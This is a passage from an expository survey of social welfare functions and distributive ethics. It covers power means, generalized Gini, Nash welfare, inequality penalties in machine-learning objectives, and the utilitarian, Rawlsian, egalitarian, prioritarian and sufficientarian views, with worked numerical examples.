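| Sum | Rises | Unchanged | Doubles |
| Sen's function | Rises | Rises | Unchanged |
| Generalized Gini | Never falls; rises if all weights are positive | Never falls; rises if each weight is below the one before | Depends on how the weights change with group size |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | Rises if all outcomes are positive | Rises if all outcomes are positive | Unchanged |
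| Maximin | Never falls | Never falls | Unchanged |
| Leximin | Ranks higher | Ranks higher | Ranking unchanged |

The geometric mean works only when every outcome is positive, because a single zero makes the score zero. Nash welfare then gives (0, 1, 1) and (0, 100, 100) the same score.

Several functions pass all five tests, so theorists have looked for further requirements, or axioms, that leave only one function or family.

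Separability is the axiom that singles out the power means. It requires that people whose outcomes do not change not affect the ranking. Sen's function violates it in the example with the bystander. For groups of three or more people with positive outcomes, only the power means satisfy separability together with anonymity, continuity, scale invariance and the strict Pareto principle. Cousins and colleagues trace the mathematics to Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman.

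Weymark used a weaker condition for the generalized Gini. Suppose two income distributions rank people in the same order. If a new source of income gives each person as much under one distribution as under the other, and keeps that order, it should not change which distribution is better.

Leximin follows from anonymity, the strict Pareto principle and an equity condition that the economist Peter Hammond proposed in 1976. Suppose two options differ only in how they affect two people, and the same person is worse off than the other under both options. Hammond's condition ranks the option that is better for the worse-off person higher, however much the other person loses. Anyone who thinks a large enough loss to the better-off person could outweigh the worse-off person's gain will reject both this condition and leximin.

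In 1950, Nash proposed four axioms for bargaining. An agreement must leave no joint gain unused, treat identical parties identically, not depend on the units or zero point of anyone's utility scale, and stay the same if unchosen alternatives are removed. The only solution that satisfies all four maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement.

The best-known argument for summing utilities is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify adding up users' utilities when training language models on human preferences. The theorem assumes that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, that society does the same and treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by the sum of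 individual utilities. The assumption that society ranks risks by expected utility is disputed, and treating people symmetrically requires a way to set one person's unit of utility equal to another's.

### What each function needs to know about people

Utilities, unlike incomes, have no common unit. Two people who rate their lives at 7 out of 10 may not be equally well off, and a reinforcement learning system may take its utilities from reward functions with different scales. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparability. How much it matters depends on the welfare function, as the next table shows. The second and third rows change only the scale used to record the first person's utilities, so all three people are as well off as before.

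| Recorded utilities | Sum | Sen's function | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | P | Q | R | S |
| First person's utilities plus 100 | P | P | Q | Q |
| First person's utilities times 10 | S | Q | R | Q |

Choosing by the sum of utilities requires comparing the sizes of people's gains, but not knowing who is worse off than whom. Adding 100 to the first person's utility under every option raises every total by 100, so the choice is still P. Multiplying that person's utility by 10 makes their gains ten times as large and moves the choice to S. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that if only gains are comparable, the sum is essentially the only rule that satisfies anonymity and the Pareto principle.

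Maximin and leximin require utility levels to be comparable across people, because applying them involves identifying the worst-off person, but they don't use the size of any gain. Replacing everyone's utility with its logarithm keeps the order of all levels, so maximin still selects S. Maximizing the sum now selects R instead of P, because adding logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying the original utilities.

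The generalized Gini requires comparing both welfare levels and gains between people, because it sorts people by level and then weighs their gains against each other. Power means also require both comparisons, as well as a meaningful zero, except in the special cases of the average, Nash welfare and the maximin limit.

Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, requires a zero point for each person but no common unit. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies the product for every outcome by 10, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. This makes Nash welfare attractive when a system serves people whose scores have unrelated units, but someone still has to choose the zero points. In bargaining, zero is each person's utility if there is no agreement. A reward function often has no natural equivalent, and rewards can be negative, so two people's losses can multiply to a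 positive product.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), a study of learning agents in simulated games, uses an offset of 5 when calculating Nash welfare. An offset affects how much inequality counts, even if the designer chose it only for convenience, such as to avoid negative numbers. Adding 1 to every outcome in the four options moves the Nash choice from R to Q, and adding 10 moves it to P. As the offset grows, differences between people become small relative to the numbers being multiplied, so Nash welfare ranks options more like the sum does.

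### Subtracting a penalty for inequality

Designers can also keep the total and its distribution as separate terms. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) contrasts welfare functions with measures such as variance or the Gini, which designers combine with total utility. Its objective is (1 − β) × total utility + β × fairness, where β lies between 0 and 1 and the fairness term can be either a welfare function or one of these measures. Such an objective is easy to adjust, but too heavy a penalty on inequality violates the Pareto principle and restores the incentive to destroy income.

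How heavily an objective can penalize inequality before it rewards destroying income depends on the inequality measure. Suppose the score is the mean minus λ times the absolute Gini, μG, which is Sen's function when λ = 1. For three people, the richest person's weight falls to zero at λ = 1.5, and at λ = 2 the weights are 7/9, 3/9 and −1/9. The planner would then score (9, 9, 30) at 6.7 and (9, 9, 9) at 9, so it could raise the score by destroying 21 units of the richest person's income. For n people, the limit is λ = n/(n − 1), which is close to 1 when n is large. Below that limit, the objective is a generalized Gini function with positive weights.

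No weight on a variance penalty is safe if outcomes can grow without limit. When the score is the mean minus λ times the variance, a gain to anyone more than 1/(2λ) above the mean lowers the score. At λ = 0.05 that threshold is 10. The richest person in P is 23 above the mean, so destroying one unit of that person's income raises the score from 3.1 to 3.5.

Using the standard deviation instead of the variance does give a safe limit on λ, but the limit shrinks as the group grows. For n people it is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.71 for three people and 0.1 for 101.

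Subtracting the ordinary Gini from total income causes a different problem, because income has a unit and the Gini doesn't. Suppose β is 0.5 and two people have 10 and 30 pounds. Destroying 20 pounds of the richer person's money lowers the Gini from 0.25 to 0, which adds 0.125 to the score, but the lost income subtracts 10. If the programmer records the same incomes in hundreds of pounds, the lost income reduces the score by only 0.1, so the planner gets a higher score by destroying the money.

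### What machine-learning researchers choose

Recent machine-learning papers often start from dissatisfaction with the plain sum. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that linear sums satisfy efficiency (the Pareto principle) and impartiality (anonymity) but generally fail equity (a strict form of the transfer principle). It adopts the generalized Gini as a canonical choice that ranges from the sum to maximin. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose the generalized Gini for the same three properties and reject maximin because it often leads to solutions that are inefficient overall.

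Nash welfare also has those properties when all outcomes are positive, so they don't single out the generalized Gini. Better technical arguments for the generalized Gini are that it accepts negative outcomes without an offset and is less sensitive to errors. Cousins and colleagues point out that an error in the estimated utilities can never produce a larger error in a generalized Gini score, whereas power means with 0 ≤ p < 1 have no such guarantee. For example, if three people have 0, 10 and 10, their geometric mean (the power mean with p = 0) is 0. If the first person's outcome is estimated at 0.01 instead, the geometric mean rises to 1.

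*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) sets requirements for a class of welfare functions instead of choosing one. The setting is a platform, such as a taxi service, that has its own revenue and also affects its drivers' earnings. The function must never fall when outcomes improve, must ignore people's identities and must be concave, meaning that a weighted average of two outcome vectors scores at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores. If everyone has c, the function must equal c, so that welfare is in the same unit as the revenue the planner weighs it against.

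Sen's function and the geometric mean meet all four requirements. The raw product does not, because it scores (9, 9, 9) at 729 instead of 9. The mean minus a variance penalty fails only the first requirement. Tu and colleagues also prove that if all participants are interchangeable, a planner can maximise their average instead, provided it uses a policy that treats them alike. Their expected outcomes are then equal, so every function in the class gives the same score. The choice of function matters when people differ in their circumstances or in what the planner can do for them.

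*GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language-model assistants, applies Nash welfare to two parties. It scores a conversation by √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. The paper requires the score to be symmetric, to rise whenever one side gains and the other does not lose, and to be zero if either side has zero. The last two requirements conflict when L is zero, because a gain in U would have to both raise the score and leave it at zero. Even when U and L are both positive, the requirements do not single out √(U × L), since the harmonic mean (the power mean at p = −1) also satisfies them. The paper also justifies the formula by the needs of optimisation, which support it more than the requirements do.

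Other researchers leave the degree of inequality aversion open. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when a generative AI tool should ask its user for more information, uses a single parameter, where 0 gives the sum, 1 gives Nash welfare and infinity gives maximin. The stated reason is that this parameter makes the trade-off between equity and efficiency explicit and can reflect different ethical or policy priorities. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists maximin, the generalized Gini and Nash welfare as popular objectives.

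A more equal division sometimes reduces the total only slightly. Kim and colleagues trained a system to move through four rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different objective. Maximising the sum gave a total return of 0.086, and maximising Nash welfare gave 0.082, about 5 per cent less. Switching from the sum to Nash welfare raised Jain's fairness index from 0.50 to almost 1. The index is 1 when all three objectives receive the same return and 1/3 when one receives everything.

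*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reports a similar result for Clean Up, a game in which agents produce apples. The training configuration with the highest total return produced 1,405 apples, while the one with the highest Nash welfare produced 1,353 and divided them far more evenly. In the game Escape Room with seven agents, Nash welfare was higher for a configuration that reached 72 per cent of the best possible result than for a more productive one that left the poorest agent with a loss. In Commons Harvest, the configurations chosen for Nash welfare made the paper's own agents equal by cutting their production to the level of a standard learning algorithm. The paper calls this the failure mode of the metric. Nash welfare is never higher for an outcome that is worse for everyone, but it can be higher for one with a much smaller total, as it is for R, with 30 units, compared with P,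 with 51.

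## Which distribution is fair: the four main positions

Philosophers defend four main positions on the moral question of whether 30 units shared almost evenly are better than 51 shared very unevenly. Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being. Prioritarians also add it up, but give more weight to benefits that go to people who are badly off. Egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself. Sufficientarians ask only whether each person has enough.

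The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a case that divides these positions. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995), the lecture that set the terms of the later debate, gives figures for choices of this kind. The city might lead to (20, 10) and the suburb to (25, 9), with the healthy child's figure first. The figures measure well-being, not money, so each unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it.

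### Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians choose the suburb, because the children's well-being totals 34 there and 30 in the city. Their welfare function is the plain sum, or equivalently the average if the number of people is fixed. The supporting theorem comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). By then many economists had given up on measuring and adding utilities, and Abram Bergson had proposed that a welfare function could take any mathematical form that suited a person's ethical views. Harsanyi argued that only one form satisfies three premises: individual rationality (each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility), social rationality (society does too) and Pareto indifference (society is indifferent between two prospects if every individual is).

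These assumptions imply that the social score is a weighted sum of individual utilities. A case with two people, Ann and Ben, shows why. Each has a utility of 1 for winning a prize and 0 for losing. One coin decides which of them wins, and another decides whether both win or neither does. Either coin gives each person a 50% chance of winning, so both are indifferent between the coins, and by Pareto indifference society must be too. Social rationality means that society scores a coin toss by averaging the scores of its two outcomes. The scores of "only Ann wins" and "only Ben wins" must therefore add up to the same number as the scores of "both win" and "neither wins". If "neither wins" scores 0, the score for "both win" is the sum of the scores for Ann winning alone and Ben winning alone, so it can't include a bonus for equality.

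Equal weights also require symmetric treatment, which involves the disputed practice of comparing utilities between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who measured happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive. Awkwardly, this means that people who perceive finer differences have more units at stake.

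Sen doubted that the utilities in the theorem measure well-being. They describe how a person chooses between gambles. Suppose everyone is cautious, so that the utility that fits their choices is the square root of their well-being. These utilities sum to 4 for well-being levels of both (4, 4) and (0, 16), although the second pair has twice the total well-being. A utilitarian in the ordinary sense would prefer (0, 16). Harsanyi answered that the risks people accept for something show how important it is to them. Anyone who rejects that answer can accept all three premises and still deny that society should maximise total well-being.

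The economist Peter Diamond objected to social rationality in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients with equal need. If giving the dose to either patient is equally good, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first patient. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second patient a fair chance. Harsanyi did not accept that society should be exempt from rules of rationality that apply to individuals. But many people share Diamond's intuition, and the fairness of chances matters in practice when a planner acts repeatedly under uncertainty.

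The most common moral complaint about utilitarianism is that the sum of well-being does not depend on who gets what. Utilitarians reply that in practice they favour a fairly equal distribution of resources, because money usually does more for people who have little of it. Parfit points out that this is not always true. Suppose two people share 100 units of income. One has a well-being equal to the square root of their income, and the other, who has a severe illness, gets half as much well-being from any given income. The sum is highest when the healthy person gets 80 units and the ill person gets 20, which gives them well-being of 8.9 and 2.2 respectively. Equal well-being would require giving 20 units to the healthy person and 80 to the ill person. Sen proposed an equity axiom under which the person who gets less well-being from any given income should receive at least as much income as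 the other, and maximising the sum violates this.

### Rawls, the veil of ignorance and the minimum

John Rawls thought that utilitarians wrongly treat trade-offs between people like trade-offs within one person's life. It can be sensible for a person to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but when one person loses and another gains, the loser is not compensated. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed that fair principles are those people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents, class or aims. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then adopt the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

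Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1953 and reached a different result. If a person choosing between societies has an equal chance of being anyone in the society they choose, their expected utility is the average utility of its members. Someone with an equal chance of being either of Nagel's children would expect 17 in the suburb and 15 in the city, so they would choose the suburb.

Rawls's veil also hides people's chances of ending up in each position. He argued that maximin, a cautious rule that judges each option by its worst possible result, is reasonable in this unusual situation for three reasons. The people choosing have no basis for estimating those chances. They can secure an acceptable minimum and care relatively little about gains above it. The alternatives could leave them with an outcome they could not accept, such as losing liberty for the sake of a higher average.

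In 1975 Harsanyi replied that maximin is a bad rule for taking risks. Under maximin, someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the plane there might crash. He added that if the people behind the veil have no information about their chances, they should treat all positions as equally likely. Maximin would also lead them to prefer a society where everyone has 10 to one where one person in a million has 9 and everyone else has 100. Rawls did not think his principle should apply to such cases. He expected that under real institutions the prospects of different groups tend to rise and fall together, so a tiny loss for the worst-off would not bring an enormous gain for everyone else.

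Harsanyi's reply is convincing against maximin as a general rule for decisions under risk, but it does less to support utilitarianism. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, observes that self-interested choice behind a veil with equal chances is already close to utilitarianism, so it cannot give utilitarianism much independent support. Suppose a policy imposes a great burden on one person to give small benefits to many others who are much better off. That person could have accepted the gamble in advance, if the chances were equal, but can still object that which gamble to take was the wrong question. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Parfit suggests asking instead which principles no one could reasonably reject. Experiments can show which gamble people take, but not whether that choice is the right test of fairness.

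Economists and computer scientists often loosely call any objective that maximises the lowest outcome "Rawlsian". Rawls's principle concerns primary goods, such as income, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect, rather than utility. It applies to the main institutions of a society, which Rawls calls its basic structure, and it ranks below the principles of liberty and opportunity. Parfit adds that it concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, not whichever individual is lowest. Maximising the lowest of four agents' rewards has none of these features.

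Rawls's text also leaves it unclear which formula he wanted. Parfit asks what the difference principle implies when a change benefits the better-off person and leaves the worse-off person as before, and he finds three incompatible answers in the same section of Rawls's book. In one passage Rawls prefers the equal distribution, which would violate the Pareto principle. In his diagram the two distributions are equally good, as they are under maximin. Elsewhere he says the principle is compatible with efficiency, so the change is an improvement, as it is under leximin. Parfit takes this last answer to be Rawls's real view, because people behind the veil have no reason to refuse gains that may turn out to be their own.

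### Equality and the levelling-down objection

Someone who would choose the city for Nagel's children may think it is bad for one child to be so much worse off than the other. Parfit distinguishes two forms of this belief. Telic egalitarians hold that inequality makes an outcome worse. Deontic egalitarians hold that people should sometimes aim for equality for another reason, usually because unequal treatment is unjust.

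Parfit's Divided World example shows the difference between telic and deontic egalitarianism. Half the world's people live on each side of the Atlantic, which nobody has yet crossed. Either one half has a well-being level of 100 and the other 200, or everyone is at 140. A telic egalitarian can say that the unequal world is worse despite its higher average, but a deontic egalitarian cannot, because nobody has acted unjustly.

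A welfare function scores outcomes, so it can express only telic egalitarianism. A deontic egalitarian designer would need rules about how the planner may treat people, either in addition to a score or instead of one.

Telic egalitarianism faces what Parfit named the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be good in at least one way, however it happens. Suppose half of a population is blind and a disaster blinds everyone else. The inequality between the blind and the sighted disappears, so a telic egalitarian must say the result is in one way better, although it helps nobody. Many people find this absurd. Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection by holding that there is reason to reduce inequality only when doing so benefits the worse off.

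Most egalitarians answer that they value other things too. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some are, but does not think anyone should blind the sighted, since "Equality is not all that matters." Parfit calls such pluralists moderate if they hold that a gain to some that harms nobody always outweighs the inequality it brings. He denies that this makes equality trivial. Moderates prefer half at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, but they can still say that half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everyone at 100, even though the average is higher, at 135.

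A generalized Gini function can express both of these judgements. With two equal groups, Sen's function puts a weight of 3/4 on the lower group and 1/4 on the higher one. It scores the three societies at 100 (everyone at 100), 125 (half at 100 and half at 200) and 102.5 (half at 70 and half at 200), so the third comes out slightly above equality. The version based on the lowest of three random draws uses weights of 7/8 and 1/8 and gives 100, 112.5 and 86.25. This places the second society above equality and the third below it, as the moderate wants.

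Pluralists can deny that levelling down makes things better overall, but they still claim that it is good in one way, and Parfit's objection is to that claim. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that the objection can be resisted. He thinks it rests on the idea that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for someone, and he rejects that idea. If the worst murderers fare better than the kindest saints, he argues, that is bad, even if it is not bad for any of them. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) replies that the objection is best understood as resting on a different idea, which Temkin's argument does not address. Parfit agrees that one can reject the idea Temkin attacks and still find it incredible that universal blindness would be in any way an improvement. He thinks the objection has great force but does not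 call it decisive.

Another egalitarian reply changes the principle. *Inequality, injustice and levelling down* (2008) defends a "common good" conception of equality, which favours states where everyone is better off over states where everyone is worse off, so it does not imply levelling down. The drawback is that the principle is no longer purely about the gaps between people, as many egalitarians wanted it to be.

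### Complaints that add up

Pluralists must also say how bad a given inequality is. Temkin argues that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a complaint against each person who is better off. He favours adding up all these complaints, because if it is bad for one person to be worse off than another, it should be worse if two people are. The badness of an inequality is then the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people.

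Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, shows that this brings the objection back for pluralists. Suppose one person has a well-being of 2 and the other n − 1 people have 1. Taking one unit from the best-off person lowers total well-being by one unit and removes n − 1 complaints of one unit each. If the objective is total well-being minus k times the sum of complaints, levelling down raises the score whenever k(n − 1) is greater than 1. At k = 0.01, this happens in any group of more than 101 people. Only k = 0 prevents it for every population size, so a pluralist who adds complaints in this way and rejects levelling down must give inequality practically no weight.

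Capping the total badness of inequality does not help, because in a large population the cap would have to be almost zero. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proposed counting equal pairs as a positive good when comparing populations of different sizes. That does not help either, because levelling down creates n − 1 equal pairs, which would be a further reason to do it.

Gustafsson notes that averages and the Gini coefficient avoid the problem. In his example the Gini is (n − 1)/(n(n + 1)), which is 0.17 for two people and 0.01 for a hundred. Sen's welfare function also avoids it, because the deprivation it subtracts from the total is the sum of these complaints divided by n. k is therefore 1/n, which is always slightly below the limit of 1/(n − 1).

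But this safety comes from making each complaint count for less as the population grows, and Temkin added complaints because more of them should be worse. Rabinowicz (2003), in *The size of inequality and its badness*, separates the two quantities in conflict here, the size of an inequality and how bad it is. The badness of an inequality between two people may depend on things other than its size, such as how badly off they both are. An egalitarian who accepts this distinction can use the gaps to describe inequality and choose the weights separately, but then needs an argument for the weights.

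### Priority for the worse off

Parfit suggested that many people who call themselves egalitarians really hold the priority view, on which "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He compares the badly off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, the disabled child's claim depends on how badly that child's life is going and would be equally strong if the child had no healthy sibling.

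The matching welfare function applies a concave function, one that rises more slowly as well-being increases, to each person's well-being and adds up the results. The square root and the logarithm are examples of concave functions, and the power means with p below 1 give the same rankings as sums of this kind. Parfit's analogy with altitude is a moral argument for separability, the axiom that singles out the power means. Sen's function, which violates separability, suits an egalitarian better.

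Much of the case for the priority view is that it supports redistribution but not levelling down. If a disaster harms the better-off and helps nobody, the score falls, and nothing about the change counts as good. The view can also explain a preference for equality in the Divided World, because it gives more weight to the worse-off half's gain of 40 units than to the better-off half's loss of 60.

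The priority view leaves open how much more weight the worse off should get, and a modest amount may not be enough to favour the more equal outcome. The product of the two levels is 20,000 in the unequal world and 19,600 in the equal one, so even Nash welfare ranks the unequal world higher. In Nagel's example of the children, favouring the city takes still steeper weights. The sum of the square roots of well-being is 8.0 for the suburb and 7.6 for the city, and Nash welfare also ranks the suburb higher. The harmonic mean, which is the power mean at p = −1, is higher for the city, at 13.3 against 13.2. Parfit accepts that people must use their judgement here, but a planner cannot, because its designer has to fix p before training.

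Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that the priority view is wrong about the difference between one person and several. Parfit's later version of their case has a man called Tom, whose well-being is equally likely to be 10 or 80. Someone who doesn't know which it is must choose between an action that would raise him from 10 to 20 and one that would raise him from 80 to 91. The second gives Tom the higher expected benefit, 5.5 units against 5. If no one else is involved, Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it reasonable to choose it for his sake, because he both bears the risk and stands to gain from it. But if Tom is certain to be at 10 and another man, Ted, at 80, they think it right to help Tom, because nothing that Ted gains can make up for Tom's loss.

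The priority view treats the two cases alike, because the weight of a benefit depends only on the level at which someone receives it. With square roots, going from 10 to 20 adds 1.3 to the score and going from 80 to 91 adds 0.6, whether the levels belong to two people or to two possible futures of one person. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the view denies the moral significance of the separateness of persons. They would explain the worse-off person's stronger claim by that person's position relative to others whose interests conflict, so unlike the priority view, their explanation depends on comparing people.

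Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) replies that giving priority to the worse-off is itself a response to the separateness of persons. A prioritarian, unlike a utilitarian, does not let one person's gain cancel another's equal loss. Parfit answers the remaining complaint, that prioritarians ignore the unity of a single life, by appealing to caution. He argues that when we choose for someone whose wishes we do not know, we should give extra weight to avoiding the worst results, even though that person could rationally take the risk. If the person can tell us their preference, respect for their autonomy may outweigh the priority weights.

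Parfit also compares two hells, neither of which contains any inequality. In the first, fifteen people each suffer agony for a hundred years. In the second, a billion people each suffer it for one minute, so the total suffering is slightly larger. Most people would say the first is worse. Prioritarians can explain this judgment, but utilitarians and egalitarians cannot. The case shows that concern for the badly off does not always depend on comparing them with others. It is weaker evidence about Tom's treatment, where the stakes are ordinary and the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit.

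The two camps are still debating. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, examines a case from Otsuka himself in which one outcome seems better than another. Prioritarians can explain why, but egalitarians apparently cannot. A planner's answer to the dispute over Tom determines whether to apply the concave function to each of a person's possible outcomes or to that person's expected outcome.

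### Two reasons for the same curve

When the outcome vector holds incomes, a concave formula such as the sum of their square roots can express two beliefs. One is the empirical belief that an extra pound does less for people who already have a lot. A utilitarian who believes this will use the formula and still count every unit of well-being equally. The other is the moral belief that a unit of well-being matters more if a badly off person receives it. Parfit says that, just as resources have diminishing marginal utility, utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance".

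The "inequality aversion" in the Atkinson index is ambiguous in the same way. A utilitarian with no aversion to inequality in well-being could choose ε = 1 based only on evidence that well-being rises with the logarithm of income.

A prioritarian who also believes that money has diminishing utility needs two curves, one to turn income into well-being and one to weight the well-being. If a designer uses one curve that already covers both beliefs, adding another counts at least one of them twice. Suppose survey respondents would accept losing up to half of a small transfer from someone with 40,000 pounds to someone with 10,000. The square root of income fits this answer, since it makes an extra pound count twice as much for the poorer person. The answer already reflects both what respondents believe about the usefulness of money and any priority they give to the poor.

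If the designer treats these square roots as utilities and takes the square root again to give priority to the worse-off, the concern for the poor is counted twice. The poorer person's extra pound then has 2.8 times the weight of the richer person's, and the planner will accept losing 65 per cent of the transfer, which nobody in the survey endorsed. The same double counting can happen when simulated workers have utilities that flatten as income rises and the designer applies a welfare function whose curvature came from judgements about income.

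If the designer estimates utilities from people's choices between gambles, a natural approach under Harsanyi's theorem, the curve may also reflect their caution about risk as well as the value of money to them. Keeping risk attitudes, the value of money and priority for the badly off separate allows the designer to correct each one. For example, new evidence that money matters less to well-being than the designer thought should change the curve from income to well-being, but not the priority given to the badly off.

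### Sufficiency and the threshold

All the positions so far imply that a difference between a millionaire and a billionaire can matter. Prioritarians would give somewhat more weight to the millionaire. *Equality, priority, and compassion* (Crisp, 2003) criticises the priority view for favouring small benefits to people who are already well off. Crisp bases special concern for others on compassion, which he thinks no longer applies once people have enough.

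The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued for sufficiency in his 1987 essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal". Frankfurt (2015), in *On Inequality*, restates the position: "What is morally important is that each should have enough." If everyone had enough money, he argues, it would not especially matter that some had more. He also thinks that comparing their income with other people's distracts people from finding out what their own lives require. Having enough means more than having the minimum needed to survive. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, explains it as a standard of reasonable contentment that can differ with each person's aims and circumstances.

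In Frankfurt's best-known example, ten people each need five units of a medicine to live, but there are only forty units. Equal shares give everyone four units, and all ten die. Giving five units each to eight people saves eight lives. This is a powerful argument against insisting on equal shares of a resource, but it does little to distinguish sufficiency from rival views. Utilitarians and prioritarians would also save eight people, because each person benefits only from receiving the fifth unit. Chung argues more generally that Frankfurt's original arguments have critical problems.

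A planner can turn sufficiency into a welfare function in two obvious ways. It can maximise the number of people who have enough, or minimise the total shortfall among everyone else. In the medicine example, the first rule favours saving eight people. The total shortfall is 10 units whether ten people each lack one unit or two people each lack five, so a planner that minimises it would be indifferent between eight survivors and none.

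The count is also seriously flawed because it gives a planner no reason to help someone far below the threshold unless the help lifts that person over it. Moving one person from just below the threshold to just above it improves the score, even if the resources come from someone already destitute.

Which option has the lowest shortfall also depends on the threshold. The next table applies the shortfall measure to the four options for three people, P = (1, 10, 40), Q = (2, 20, 20), R = (8, 10, 12) and S = (9, 9, 9). The lowest shortfall in each row is in bold.

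| Threshold | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | **0** |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | **2** | 3 |
| 20 | 29 | **18** | 30 | 33 |
| 40 | **69** | 78 | 90 | 93 |

Each option is the best choice at some threshold. With the threshold at 9, a planner would make the same choice as under maximin. At 40, the planner would make the same choice as under the plain sum, because nobody is above the threshold and minimising the shortfall means maximising the total. A designer who adopts sufficiency to avoid arguing about inequality aversion has to argue about the threshold instead, and raising it from 9 to 10 is enough to reverse the choice between R and S.

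Sufficientarians can reply that some thresholds are less arbitrary than these numbers. A medicine does not work below a certain dose, and a family cannot pay for food and rent below a certain income. But Frankfurt's standard of contentment varies with people's aims, so a planner would need a separate threshold for each person. People with more expensive aims would then have more to gain from the planner's decisions.

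Another reply combines sufficiency with priority. Benefits below the threshold get more weight the worse off the recipient is, while benefits above it all get the same, smaller weight. This gives the planner a reason to help people who will never reach the threshold, and gains above it still count. But it gives up Frankfurt's claim that having enough is all that matters, and the result is a prioritarian formula with a kink at the threshold.

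## What a score of outcomes leaves out: needs, responsibility, history and power

All four positions require someone to decide what the entries in the outcome vector measure. Sen (1979) argued in *Equality of What?* that the two usual candidates, utility and goods such as income, both miss something important about people's needs. Other critics object to scoring outcomes at all, because a list of outcomes does not show who chose what, how people acquired their holdings or who has power over whom.

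### Equal incomes and unequal needs

Suppose Rosa and Sam each have an income of 20. Rosa uses a wheelchair and spends 12 on care and adapted transport, which Sam does not need. She also owns a flat she inherited, and she is cheerful and rates her life slightly higher than Sam rates his.

| What the entry measures | Rosa | Sam | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| Wealth | 150 | 0 | Sam |
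| Satisfaction with life, out of 10 | 8 | 7 | Sam |
| Income after the costs of disability | 8 | 20 | Rosa |
| Days a week they can get across town | 3 | 7 | Rosa |

A planner could take 6 from Sam and pay it to Rosa. Rosa's income would then be 26 and Sam's 14, and the Gini would rise from 0 to 0.15. If incomes are measured after the costs of disability, the same transfer would change Rosa's from 8 to 14 and Sam's from 20 to 14, and the Gini would fall from 0.21 to 0. A planner that minimises the Gini would therefore reject the transfer if it measures income before those costs, and choose it if it measures income after them.

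Sen used a case like Rosa's against three theories. A utilitarian may give a disabled person less income than others if she gets less utility from each unit of income. Rawls's difference principle counts primary goods, so it gives her nothing extra if her income matches other people's. Leximin applied to utility gives her more only if she is less happy than others. If a sunny temperament or low expectations keep her as happy as they are, she gets nothing extra. Sen thought she still had a claim, based on what she was able to do. He proposed equality of "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, to get enough food, clothing and shelter, and to take part in the life of the community.

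He accused Rawls of an element of "fetishism" because Rawls counted goods instead of what goods do for people. Rawls had argued that such hard cases can distract our moral judgement by arousing pity. But people's needs also vary with health, climate, work and even body size, so the problem goes well beyond a few hard cases.

Another drawback of utility, which Rawls pointed out, is that a planner that maximises total satisfaction has to count any enjoyment people get from discriminating against others, according to its intensity. Sen adds that to object to this, one need only think that such pleasure counts for less than an equally intense pleasure from food or leisure, not that it is worthless.

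The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a broader measure of resources in 1981. He imagined shipwrecked survivors who bid for everything on an island, each with the same number of clamshells. The division is fair if nobody prefers another person's bundle. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, explains that prices in this auction measure what other people give up, so someone who can only be happy with champagne gets no larger share. For disabilities, Dworkin asked what insurance people would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk. If they would have chosen cover that pays 9 a year, Rosa is owed 9, although her costs are 12.

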